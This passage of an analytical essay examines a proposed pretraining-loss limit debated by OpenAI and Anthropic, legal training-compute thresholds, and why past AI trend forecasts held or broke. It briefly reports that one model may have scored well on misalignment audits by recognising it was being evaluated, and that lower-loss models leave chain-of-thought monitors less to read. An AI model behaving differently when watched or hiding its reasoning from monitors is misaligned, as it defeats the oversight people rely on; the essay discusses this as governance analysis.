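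The most direct evidence is inside the company. Comparing estimates of algorithmic progress with records of when researchers began using each model could show whether gains came before or after AI assistance. METR saw some of this material but could not publish it. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regularly publishing figures on how much of the company's AI research is done by AI and how the company divides its compute. The compute figures could help rule out a change in resources as the cause of any gains. The share of work done by AI is weaker evidence, because AI could do most of the work while experiments still limit how fast research advances.

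## A proposed limit on pretraining loss

Outsiders cannot easily check Anthropic's acceleration threshold, because it depends on an index built mostly from the company's own benchmarks. On November 22, 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that AI companies base shared limits on a simpler quantity, the pretraining loss of their models. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) also includes OpenAI's pretraining losses, although companies usually keep such figures secret. Anthropic published its losses twelve days later, along with objections to the plan.

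### The proposal and the reasons for it

Developers would agree on a loss and promise not to go below it until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough to meet a stated milestone. They would then set the next limit. Pachocki's example of a milestone is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, the practice of checking for misconduct in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes the central passage, which gives no value for the first limit and allows measurements other than loss.

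Pachocki thinks most techniques in modern AI harness abilities that all come from training a model to predict a very large body of data. Prediction is equivalent to compression, because a token the model expected with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to store. If surprising new abilities come mainly from better compression, loss tracks their common source, no matter how much of the development work AI does. A Chinese account of the debate, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives his other reasons. Loss sums up broad ability in one number and doesn't max out as benchmarks do. It might give early warning of abilities nobody has tested for, and developers can measure it before reinforcement learning begins.

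Pachocki also names four difficulties, which Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, list:

- Losses are hard to compare across companies.
- A loss value is detached from the tests that developers can act on.
- Loss leaves out advances made outside pretraining.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss a model could reach.

### OpenAI's losses and the break in 2026

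OpenAI measured its models' loss on a fixed set of its own code that it had kept out of training. overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026) gives losses of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 0.761, and an unreleased model from November reached 0.732. A loss of 0.99 means that the model gave the correct next token a geometric mean probability of 37 percent, compared with 47 percent for Astra.

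*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, METR, 2026) fits two straight segments to the losses of OpenAI's models by release date. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, or 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes the unreleased model.

The first segment averages over two different periods. Loss fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023. Apart from a dip with the larger GPT-4.5, it then barely moved for almost three years, as Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*. The 2026 pace is therefore remarkable compared with the flat period, but much less so compared with the drop from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

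The amount of warning time depends heavily on the assumed rate at which loss falls. Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" at losses of about 0.68 to 0.70. The table shows how long OpenAI would take to reach that range from 0.732 at three rates. The middle rate is the average from GPT-4 to the unreleased model.

| Fall in loss per year | Time to reach 0.70 | Time to reach 0.68 |
|---|---|---|
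| 0.156 (since February 2026) | 2.5 months | 4 months |
| 0.05 (average since GPT-4) | 8 months | 12 months |
| 0.022 (until February 2026) | 17 months | 28 months |

### Possible causes of the break

Loss would be expected to fall faster if AI were speeding up research in general, but ordinary causes could have the same effect. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) criticises METR for leaving out what gw considers the default explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Around March 2026, close to the break, it completed a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. OpenAI could then make good use of computing power that it previously could not. gw estimates that Spud and the base model of GPT-6.2 Astra are five or six months apart, and outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take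 three to four months, so there was time for a further scale-up.

If gw is right, much of the fall since February is delayed progress, and the middle row of the table is a better guide than the top one. Pachocki is more optimistic about the pace. He thinks a similar burst of discoveries in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them (Lorica, 2026, *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*). Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute (2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). That would help separate the two parts of gw's explanation, because more compute moves a model along a scaling curve, while better methods lower the curve.

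Another objection, from Mowshowitz, is that the chart may not correct for OpenAI's change of tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer splits the same code into 5 percent fewer tokens, the same total loss gives a higher loss per token, and GPT-4o's 0.904 corresponds to about 0.86 on GPT-4's scale. The flat stretch would then hide real progress, so the old slope would be too shallow and the sevenfold ratio too high. But a change of tokenizer in 2024 cannot explain a fall in loss during 2026.

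OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. Every model is tested on the same code, so an unusually easy or hard sample shifts all the losses in the same direction and matters less for the slope. A test set that favors newer models would be a more serious problem. Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is a measurement artifact. One of his criticisms is that developers now focus more on code when training models, so a model could improve on OpenAI's test without improving as much on other text.

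Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* offers some evidence against this. He measured the losses of 19 open-weight models on three data mixes (web text, code and miscellaneous text). Losses on the three mixes correlated strongly, and his main result did not depend on which one he used. However, losses on individual datasets sometimes correlated less well, and OpenAI's chart uses a single small dataset.

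Anthropic's losses offer a better check, because the company measured different models on different data. They fell from 0.313 for Claude 1 in March 2023 to 0.279 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, or by 0.018 a year. By November 2026 Anthropic's best internal model had reached 0.225, a fall of 0.031 a year since Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The later rate is somewhat lower if only released models are counted. Pretraining progress therefore seems to have sped up at both companies, so the speed-up is unlikely to be purely an artifact, but Anthropic's is less than twofold. OpenAI's sevenfold change probably reflects something particular to that company, such as the stalled scale-up that gw describes.

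### Why one number cannot bind both companies

On the published figures, a common limit of 0.70 would have ruled out Claude 1, a far weaker model than GPT-6.2 Astra. Davidmanheim explains that the companies' values differ partly because Anthropic's tokenizer uses more tokens per word, so each token carries less of the loss. Each company also uses its own test data. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic compares only the shapes of the two curves for these reasons.

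This difficulty looks solvable. Developers could run their models on the same text and divide the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens. In reply to Davidmanheim's criticism, OpenAI employees said this adjustment was not hard, and Larsen and colleagues think a third party could easily build a shared test set.

### Abilities that loss does not register

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 study of scaling laws, wrote Anthropic's reply. He calls loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but sees three drawbacks to using it as a limit. One is that loss does not measure what reinforcement learning adds. The table lists OpenAI's losses alongside scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, as 机器之心 reports them.

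| Model | Pretraining loss | Index score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 176.4 |

From GPT-4o to o3, loss fell by 0.002, about a month's progress at OpenAI's old rate. But the index score rose by 22 points, about a year and a half of progress at Anthropic's rate before its own progress sped up. A loss limit of 0.89 would have allowed o3 and forbidden GPT-4.5, although o3 scores 12 points higher. Letting a model reason longer before it answers does not lower its loss, according to overfeed.news.

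According to Faisal, Kaplan concludes that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most. A low loss is therefore good evidence that a model can do a lot. But a safety limit should reassure people that the models it permits, which are those with a high loss, are not too capable, and a high loss is poor evidence of that.

Ivanov estimated how much progress a limit would leave untouched. He fitted the index scores of his 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with

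score = a − b·(loss) + c·(release date)

where the loss is that of the base model, corrected for differences in tokenizers. The constant c is the yearly gain at a fixed loss. It came to 6.9 points, with a 95 percent interval of 4.8 to 9.0, while the best open models gained 13.3 points a year overall. Models at a fixed loss thus improved 52 percent as fast as the frontier, with an interval of 35 to 75 percent.

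Ivanov infers that a limit could at most halve the pace of progress, if his result carries over to the leading companies' models, which he considers far from certain. His estimate comes from a period when developers were free to improve both stages of training. Under a limit, they would have more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, and progress at a fixed loss might speed up. METR's comparison at OpenAI also shows a loose link between loss and the capabilities index. According to 机器之心, METR estimated that progress on loss sped up 4 to 10 times and found no similar speed-up on the index.

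### How companies might respond to a limit

Kaplan's second drawback is that developers could raise a model's loss on purpose at almost no cost. They could change how the learning rate falls at the end of a run, train with a different objective, or test on data formatted differently from the training data. Customers do not pay for low pretraining loss, so the market would not discourage this. Lowering a model's score on the capabilities index would require making the product worse or misreporting the result, which an auditor could detect more easily.

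Larsen and colleagues, who write for the AI Futures Project, give the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It assigns Z a probability of zero, and the negative logarithm of zero is infinite, so its average loss is infinite on any text containing a Z. The model could still be extremely capable. Auditors would notice that trick, but to catch subtler ones they might have to read the training code and datasets, or train the model briefly to bring out abilities the company had hidden. Some cases would be ambiguous even if the company acted in good faith. For example, it might switch to predicting several tokens at once for sound technical reasons and raise the model's measured loss as a side effect.

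The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining could push companies towards smaller base models with much heavier reinforcement learning. Kaplan thinks this might be less safe, because intense optimisation amplifies any flaw in how a training task rewards a model, and Anthropic runs thousands of such tasks. He reports that in automated audits of recent models, misalignment scores (lower is better) fall as the base models get stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

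Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the model most aware of being evaluated, so part of its good score may come from recognising the audit. Stronger base models also bring a danger of their own, because OpenAI found that as loss falls, models can do more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves monitors less to read. This was one of Pachocki's reasons for wanting a limit. Kaplan replies that the models used as monitors improve too. Four scores from one company are not enough to show which danger is greater.

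A limit would also leave companies free to keep improving their training methods. Suppose a developer stays at a loss of 0.70 for two years while finding improvements that would lower it by 0.05 a year. When the limit ends, its next model could reach 0.60. Larsen and colleagues call this an overhang, and add that a rival could steal the unused methods or a company could break the agreement and catch up quickly. Regular testing would give little protection against such a jump, since it relies on each model being only moderately stronger than the last.

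Larsen and colleagues still favour the proposal. They argue that an overhang makes a limit harmful only if the faster progress after the limit is lifted outweighs the time gained before, and that regulators might lift it gradually or never. They expect others to notice serious gaming of the rules and improve them. They also consider it plausible that today's base models are already good enough for further training to produce a superhuman AI researcher, but they treat this as a reason to add other limits, above all on new pretraining methods. They want a third party to judge compliance, but Pachocki did not name anyone for this role.

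Zach Stein-Perlman, in a more critical reply to Davidmanheim, prefers limits on the compute that companies may use and doubts that anyone will soon know how to get strong evidence that it is safe to resume. This doubt is more about the milestone for lifting the limit than about the use of loss as the metric. If no one can tell when monitoring is good enough, the limit becomes either permanent or subject to negotiation.

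Kaplan would keep loss as an early warning and add three measures: a score for general capability after all training, direct tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the results on unreleased models. He also points to a proposal by Dario Amodei that companies wait a set number of days before using a new frontier model for their own research. The general capability score would have shown the gap between GPT-4o and o3. But any limit based on that score would apply later in development, after the company had trained the stronger model.

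### Measuring loss and predicting abilities

Enforcing a limit requires no forecast, because a developer only has to measure the loss of its base model and compare it with an agreed number. The comparison is equally valid whether loss is falling by 0.022 or 0.156 a year. Predicting which abilities will appear at a given loss is much harder, since it requires a relation between loss and ability that still holds at losses no model has reached.

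Pachocki's window of 0.68 to 0.70 is a prediction of this second kind. He bases it on recent progress, in which a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. But he writes that he does not know what the next capabilities will be, and that developers may not be testing for them. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI's chart matches abilities to losses only after those abilities had appeared, and the models it covers also differed in their reinforcement learning. At a loss of 0.69, a model gives the correct next token a probability of one half, but there is no known reason for any skill to appear at that point.

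Not knowing the lowest possible loss adds to the problem. On OpenAI's code, going from 0.76 to 0.70 removes 38 percent of the loss that training can still remove if the floor is 0.60, but only 13 percent if it is 0.30. A forecaster who assumes that abilities depend on this percentage would expect very different models in the two cases, and the published losses do not show which floor is right.

Whoever sets a limit therefore has to decide how much to rely on the prediction. Larsen and colleagues analyse a version in which companies train nothing with a lower loss than today's models for the next few months. This version rests on the judgement that today's models are already as capable as people can safely manage, so it doesn't require a prediction about what happens at 0.70. A limit of 0.70 would let OpenAI train a model with a lower loss than its unreleased model, which is at 0.732, and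 assumes that no unmanageable ability appears between those two values.

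## Training-compute thresholds in law

A limit on pretraining loss would bind only the companies that agreed to it, but several governments have already attached legal duties to a cruder measure, the amount of compute used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have generally been more capable, so lawmakers can use compute to choose which models need attention without first agreeing on how to test them. Whether a threshold still covers the right models a few years later depends on how fast training compute grows and how much capability a given amount of compute produces.

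### Where the duties begin

| Rule | Threshold | Main effect above the threshold | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk | In force |
| US executive order of 2023 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Public safety information, incident reports | In force since January 2026 |
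| New York's RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Public safety information, incident reports | Takes effect in January 2027 |

Under the EU's AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high impact capabilities" and therefore poses systemic risk. Its developer must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can also place a model in this category on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, according to *Article 51*, the Commission's online edition of the law as of July 27, 2026. The threshold is still 10^25 in that edition, which includes the package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus.

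A lower threshold helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The Commission's 2025 guidelines use 10^23 FLOP, together with the ability to generate language, images or video and to do a wide range of tasks. But a smaller model can still qualify and a larger one can fall outside the definition, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

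In the United States, an executive order of October 2023 required developers to tell the federal government about models trained with more than 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order, but California's SB 53 uses the same threshold for general-purpose models. Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification.

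New York amended its frontier AI law before it took effect. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) compares the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 with the version amended on March 27, 2026. The first version covered models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in compute. It also covered models trained to imitate a frontier model, a process called distillation. The amendment removed the cost test, the distillation clause, and a ban on releasing models that pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

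The amended text, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, defines a frontier model almost exactly as California does. A company becomes a "frontier developer" as soon as it starts training a model it intends to take past 10^26 operations, so some duties can begin before the run ends. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, the same revenue test California uses. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and send regulators summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

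In March 2026 the White House was urging Congress to override state AI laws, but the law firm Cooley notes that both state laws remain in force until Congress or the courts act.

None of these laws forbids a model merely because its training compute exceeds a threshold. The developer of a harmless model above the threshold has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork, but regulators may not learn in time about a dangerous model that falls below it.

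### The growth trend that broke

OpenAI's *AI and compute* (May 2018) reported that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown roughly tenfold a year. Training compute grew 300,000-fold between AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 Go-playing program. Doubling every two years, the pace of Moore's Law for computer chips, would have given only a sevenfold increase.

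OpenAI attributed most of the growth in training compute to researchers finding ways to use more chips in parallel and being willing to pay for them. It acknowledged that cost would eventually limit the number of chips, and physics their efficiency. But the largest runs used hardware worth only single-digit millions of dollars, while the world spent about $1 trillion a year on computer hardware. OpenAI therefore considered absolute limits far away and thought the trend could last several more years.

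Those limits were closer than they looked. Suppose the hardware for the largest run cost $5 million in 2018 and chip performance per dollar improved by 49 percent a year, the rate Epoch AI has measured since 2023. If compute grew tenfold a year, the hardware cost would grow 6.7-fold a year and reach $1 trillion in under six and a half years.

The trend stopped holding almost immediately. According to *“AI and Compute” trend isn’t predictive of what is happening*, the compute used in the largest training runs doubled less than once between 2018 and 2021. Continuing the trend would have required about ten doublings, or roughly a thousandfold increase.

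A legislator who had trusted the 2018 trend would have expected models to cross a threshold of 10^26 FLOP years too early. OpenAI's figures put AlphaGo Zero's training compute at about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP. If compute had kept doubling every 3.4 months from there, the first model above 10^26 FLOP would have appeared in mid-2020. The first that Epoch AI identified was xAI's Grok-3, in February 2025.

Training compute has grown more slowly since 2020 than the 2018 trend, but much more steadily. Epoch AI estimates that it grows fivefold a year for frontier language models, with a 90 percent interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, the compute used in the largest runs increases by a factor of ten in about 17 months. Raising a threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 therefore only offsets about 17 months of growth.

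The largest known training run, which produced Grok 4 (released in July 2025), used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the European threshold and five times the American ones. Developers often do not disclose their training compute, so larger runs may have gone unreported.

The present rate also depends on conditions that can change. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* explains that OpenAI and Anthropic have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing because they use only part of it. Once they use a much larger share, their growth will depend more directly on total chip production. The computing power of chips sold is growing 2.5-fold a year. If training runs stop getting longer, as they may around 2027, fivefold growth in training compute would double the largest run's share of the world's supply each year. A share of 1 percent would become 64 percent in six years.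 Faster chip production could delay the slowdown, but yearly spending on AI infrastructure is already approaching $1 trillion.

### How many models will pass each threshold

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast how many released models would exceed each legal threshold. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year, a weighted average of a historical rate of 6.3 and another forecaster's estimate of 3.4. They allocated 30 to 40 percent of this compute to training released models and divided that share among models of different sizes in the proportions seen from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90 percent intervals in brackets.

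| By the end of | Models above 10^25 FLOP | Models above 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) |

The number of models above a fixed threshold grows more slowly than compute because of how developers divide compute among models of different sizes. Models in each tenfold size range have together received roughly ten times as much compute as those in the range below, so each range contains about the same number of models. In the forecast, about 15 new models a year fall within a factor of ten of the largest run. If the largest run grows 4.1-fold a year, it moves up by 0.61 of a tenfold range, and about nine more models pass a fixed threshold each year than the year before. The medians follow this pattern closely, with 32 new models above 10^25 FLOP in 2026, 40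 in 2027 and 48 in 2028. The cumulative total therefore grows roughly with the square of time.

The early counts fit the forecasts. At the end of December 2023, the month negotiators agreed on the AI Act, only four known models exceeded 10^25 FLOP. By April 2025 there were about 30, and two had exceeded 10^26. A list from Epoch AI running to about mid-2025 has 33 models at or above 10^25, close to halfway between the forecasts for the ends of 2024 and 2025. The list ends too early to test the forecasts for 2026, which have the number above 10^26 more than tripling that year.

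Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and every observed count fell inside their 90 percent intervals. They call this considerable evidence for the forecasts, but it is weaker than that because they had fitted the method to data from 2017 to 2023, which includes the test years. Some intervals were also wide. For models above 10^23 FLOP in 2023, the interval ran from 36 to 128 and the observed count was 54.

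Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a central estimate of about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, close to Kumar and Manning's 24. Both forecasts use Epoch AI's database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they used independent data. Epoch AI's less aggressive scenario gives 10 models by the start of 2027 and 61 by 2030, while its more aggressive scenario gives 80 and 528.

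Both forecasts probably undercount models far below the frontier, because the database includes only notable models, such as those that are widely used or highly cited. By May 2025, at least 324 models had probably exceeded 10^23 FLOP, but only 156 of them counted as notable. As the frontier rises further above 10^25 FLOP, more of the models above that threshold will be little known.

The counts are also uncertain. Epoch AI rates its estimates as high-precision for only 9 of the 33 models on its list, and it could not rule out that another 22 belonged there. Where developers disclosed too little, it often inferred compute from benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2. A model with an estimated 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP could easily lie on either side of the European threshold. Inferring compute from benchmark scores is also circular for legal purposes, because the law uses compute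 to estimate capability. A regulator that wants a measure of compute independent of capability needs the developer's records.

### What a given amount of compute can do

Even when training compute is counted exactly, it becomes a worse measure of a model's capabilities each year, because better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with less compute. If the requirement falls threefold a year, a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP takes 10^25 about two years later. Estimates of the rate differ enormously. The LessWrong post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that the requirement might fall 60-fold a year for capabilities that some model already has, which would shorten the two years to seven months. A commenter on the post thinks 60-fold is too high and threefold too low.

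Anthropic's old testing schedule allowed for such gains by using effective compute, and a limit on loss would reflect those made in pretraining. The legal thresholds count raw operations, and they leave out experiments. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, AI companies use a lot of compute to find the best training recipes before committing to a long run. A company could use 10^27 FLOP on experiments, train the final model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and stay below the American thresholds.

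Distillation makes training compute a less reliable measure of capability. Suppose a developer trains a large model with 5 × 10^26 FLOP and uses its answers to train a small one with 5 × 10^24. The small model may have much of the large one's skill, but it is below every threshold for frontier or high-risk models in the table of laws. The New York definition adds the compute of later modifications to the original model's compute, but a distilled model is a new model, so its teacher's compute probably does not count. New York's original distillation clause would have covered this case.

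Reinforcement learning counts towards the compute totals used in American law, and Cooley points out that later training can push a model over the threshold even if its original run stayed below it. But Ord pointed out that reinforcement learning began as a tiny share of training compute, so its first large gains barely changed a total measured in powers of ten. OpenAI's o1 was far more capable than GPT-4o at the same pretraining loss.

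A model can also reason for longer when it answers, which uses compute after training that doesn't count toward the legal total. This can raise scores greatly, as it did for o1 in the results Ord analysed. Two users of the same model may therefore get very different capabilities from it, depending on how much they can afford to spend on each answer.

Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. They looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score at different dates on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill. In an example far above the average rate, the cost of scoring 75 percent on a set of PhD-level science questions fell from 30 cents a question to 0.04 cents in just under 18 months. That is a 750-fold drop, while the average rate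 would give less than 50-fold.

Other estimates are lower or vary more. *The Price of Progress (2025)* estimates that costs fall fivefold to tenfold a year. It also cites earlier work in which the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on one mathematics test and only 3.2-fold on another. A single average is therefore a poor guide to how quickly a particular dangerous skill will become cheap.

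These figures measure the price of running a model, not the compute needed to train it. Cheaper chips explain only a small part of the fall. Chips improve by 49 percent a year, and dividing 13 by 1.49 leaves a factor of almost nine for smaller models, better methods and price cuts. If the saving comes from a smaller model, training compute may have fallen too, but a developer can also train a small model for much longer to make it cheap to run. The 13-fold rate is therefore evidence that capabilities spread quickly, but only indirect evidence that models with those capabilities can be trained with less compute than a legal threshold.

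Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less. At six FLOP per parameter per token, the developer of such a model with 30 billion parameters would need about 56 trillion tokens to reach 10^25 FLOP and 560 trillion to reach 10^26. The latter is far more text than developers are known to have used. A capability that appears this year in a model above the American thresholds may therefore be available next year in one well below them.

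Even among the largest models, training compute is only loosely linked to capability. xAI pretrained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but the publication Transformer reports that evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

### Compute as a first filter

In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), the AI researcher Sara Hooker argued that legal thresholds based on training compute are shortsighted and likely to fail. In her view, the relationship between compute and risk is highly uncertain and changing rapidly, and lawmakers who rely on it overestimate how well anyone can predict which abilities appear at which scale. If governments use thresholds anyway, she recommends adjusting the number as models change and combining compute with other measures of risk.

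Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler defended a narrower use of compute the same year in *Training Compute Thresholds*. As Kumar and Manning summarise their case, compute works as an initial filter for identifying models that deserve further scrutiny. It correlates with capability and is easier to measure than other inputs to AI development. A developer can also calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to benchmark. Heim and Koessler did not think compute alone should determine which safeguards a model needs.

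The two positions conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Benchmark scores support Hooker's claim about prediction, since individual skills often fail to follow a smooth trend. But a filter can work without predicting which skill appears at 10^26 FLOP, as long as the first model with a new dangerous skill is unlikely to fall below the threshold. Frontier developers have mostly reached new levels of general capability with very large training runs, so the filter has a reasonable chance of catching that model.

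A compute threshold is a much weaker filter for later models. As more efficient training methods spread, an equally capable and equally dangerous model can fall below the threshold. The California Legislature's findings in *California SB 53* (2025) acknowledge that models from smaller companies or from behind the frontier may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that this may require further legislation. A threshold can therefore justify testing the models above it, but it is poor evidence that the models below it are safe.

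### What happens when the trends move

The two trends give regulators opposite reasons to change a fixed compute threshold, so no single new value solves both problems. As more models pass the threshold, raising it would let regulators concentrate on the most capable ones. But dangerous skills require less compute as algorithms improve, which is a reason to lower it.

| Design | If training runs grow faster | If algorithms improve faster |
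|---|---|---|
| Fixed number, as in California and New York | The law covers more models | More capable models escape the law |
| Adjustable number with designation, as in the EU | The Commission can raise the number | The Commission can lower the number or designate individual models |
| Fraction of the largest run so far | The law covers about as many models as before | Capable small models escape the law |

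The European design is the most flexible. Article 51 directs the Commission to amend the thresholds when necessary to keep up with the state of the art, for example when algorithms improve or hardware becomes more efficient. The Commission can raise or lower them. For distilled models, using its power to designate a model by decision is better than lowering the threshold, because it can cover one capable small model without also covering hundreds of ordinary ones. But the Commission first has to learn that the model is capable, which it can't do from the compute threshold.

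In New York, a new office in the Department of Financial Services will recommend updates to the law each year from January 2028. It can also write rules and consider additional reporting requirements. But the 10^26 threshold is in the statute, so changing it probably requires another vote of the legislature. California's law gives its agency no comparable power to write rules. If the largest training runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will grow about 25-fold between January 2026, when California's law took effect, and New York's first yearly report.

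Kumar and Manning examine a threshold that rises with the compute of the largest model. Every three months, for example, a regulator could cover all new models that use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest model so far. The median forecast under this rule is 14 to 16 models a year from 2025 to 2028, with no upward trend, which would make it easier for a regulator to plan its staffing. The intervals are still wide, from 7 to 35 models in 2028.

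Such a rule makes coverage depend on a single company's largest run. Among models released before 2025 that have a numerical estimate on Epoch AI's list, the largest was Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so the line would have been at 5 × 10^24. Grok-3 used an estimated 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP and would have raised the line about ninefold. The rule would then no longer have covered new models trained with as much compute as GPT-4o (3.8 × 10^25 FLOP), even though models of that size were no less capable than before. Kumar and Manning accept that the choice of rule depends on whether danger comes from a model's absolute scale or from its position relative to the frontier. A model that can help someone make a biological weapon is no less dangerous because a larger model exists.

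## Why some trends held and others broke

Each of the eight cases depends on a past pattern continuing, but in most of them part of the pattern did not continue. Several had more than one fault, so the table's last column lists the assumption whose failure mattered most.

| Case | What was measured | Functional form | Distance extrapolated | What happened | Assumption that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
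| Sizing laws of 2020 | Best model size for a compute budget | Power law | 100- to 350-fold in parameters | Loss kept falling, but the recommended models were far too large | Measure: small models were miscounted and badly tuned |
| Benchmark forecasts | Scores on single skills | Power law or S-curve | Twofold to 1,000-fold in compute | Most HumanEval forecasts held, but only 18 of 46 tasks in a later check improved predictably | Form |
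| Rare harmful replies | Risk of the worst query | Straight line in the tail | Up to about 1,000-fold in queries | Fair on similar queries, too low for all eleven models on real toxic prompts | Range: the test lacked rare kinds of prompt |
| Time horizons | Task length at 50 percent success | Exponential over time | 20 months | Nearly seven times the length that the old rate implied | Cause: the forces behind the growth changed |
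| Testing at intervals | Effective compute | Smooth rise, no fitted curve | Fourfold, or three to six months | Anthropic could not establish its buffer and dropped the fixed step | Link to harm |
| Acceleration threshold | Anthropic's capabilities index | Two lines joined at a bend | To unnamed future models | Pace about 1.9 times the old one, for disputed reasons | Cause |
| Loss limit | Pretraining loss on OpenAI's code | Two straight segments over time | From 0.732 to about 0.70 or 0.68 | Models with almost equal loss differed by 22 index points | Link to harm |
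| Legal compute thresholds | Compute of the largest runs | Exponential over time | Three years from 2018 | Less than one doubling instead of about ten | Cause: spending could not keep pace |

How far a trend was extrapolated does not fully explain whether it held. OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss held over a ten-thousandfold increase in compute, while a forecast for toxic prompts failed after an eightfold increase in the number of prompts. OpenAI's training runs differed mainly in scale, but the larger set of prompts probably included kinds that the smaller set lacked.

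Nobody holds conditions constant for a trend over calendar time, and all four such trends in the table changed pace. Three sped up (time horizons, Anthropic's index and OpenAI's loss) and one slowed down (training compute after 2018). A forecaster who always expected growth to flatten would have been wrong about most of them. For interval testing and the loss limit, a more accurate curve would not have helped much, because the weakness was in inferring the danger from the measured quantity.

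Anyone who extrapolates a trend assumes that whatever produced it will continue. That assumption can rest on an explanation of the trend, on the record of similar trends or, without either, on a general rule for reasoning when little is known.

### Two explanations of power-law loss

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer et al., 2021) traces the power law to the geometry of the data. A photograph with a million pixels could vary in a million independent ways, but real photographs vary in far fewer, such as the lighting and the angle. The number of independent ways the data actually varies is its intrinsic dimension, d. On this account, a model divides the space of likely inputs into regions and makes a separate prediction in each. More parameters or more data allow smaller regions, but halving their width takes 2^d times as many parameters or data points. Loss therefore falls as a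 power law whose exponent is proportional to 1/d.

Sharma and Kaplan (2020), in *A Neural Scaling Law from the Dimension of the Data Manifold*, put the exponent relating loss to parameter count at about 4/d, where d is the dimension of the data manifold. If d were 40, the exponent would be 0.1, and a model with ten times the parameters would have a loss about 21 percent lower.

Bahri and colleagues tested this with artificial data from a "teacher" network, which let them choose the dimension. The exponents of the "student" networks closely matched 4/d. On standard image collections the relationship was less clear. For text, the rule implies about 53 dimensions using the 2020 exponent for parameters, 0.076, but about 12 using the 2022 exponent of 0.34. Part of the gap arises because the 2020 law has no floor. But because these dimensions are calculated from the fitted curves, they provide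 little evidence that the curves are correct.

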